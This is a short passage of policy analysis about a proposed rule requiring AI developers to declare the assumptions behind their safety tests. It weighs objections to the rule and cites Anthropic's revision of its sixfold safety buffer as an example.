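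Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally applies here too. A rule in one country would slow the developers it covers, while others might continue with weaker safeguards. This is a reason to seek agreement between countries, but it is a weaker objection to the duty to declare, which burdens developers far less than a halt.

Companies could also treat declarations as a formality, writing plausible reasons for tests they have already chosen. Some details can't be made public, because explaining why a biological test might miss a threat could help someone create that threat. Confidential review would reduce this danger, but the public would have to rely on the reviewers.

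Anthropic declared this assumption as a number, a sixfold buffer, in its first policy, so it could check the buffer a year later. It found that its tests could not establish the buffer, and it published that finding. But it responded by changing the policy and did not pause development. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, it would have had to stop until it could defend the buffer or find another way to show that its next model would be safe.
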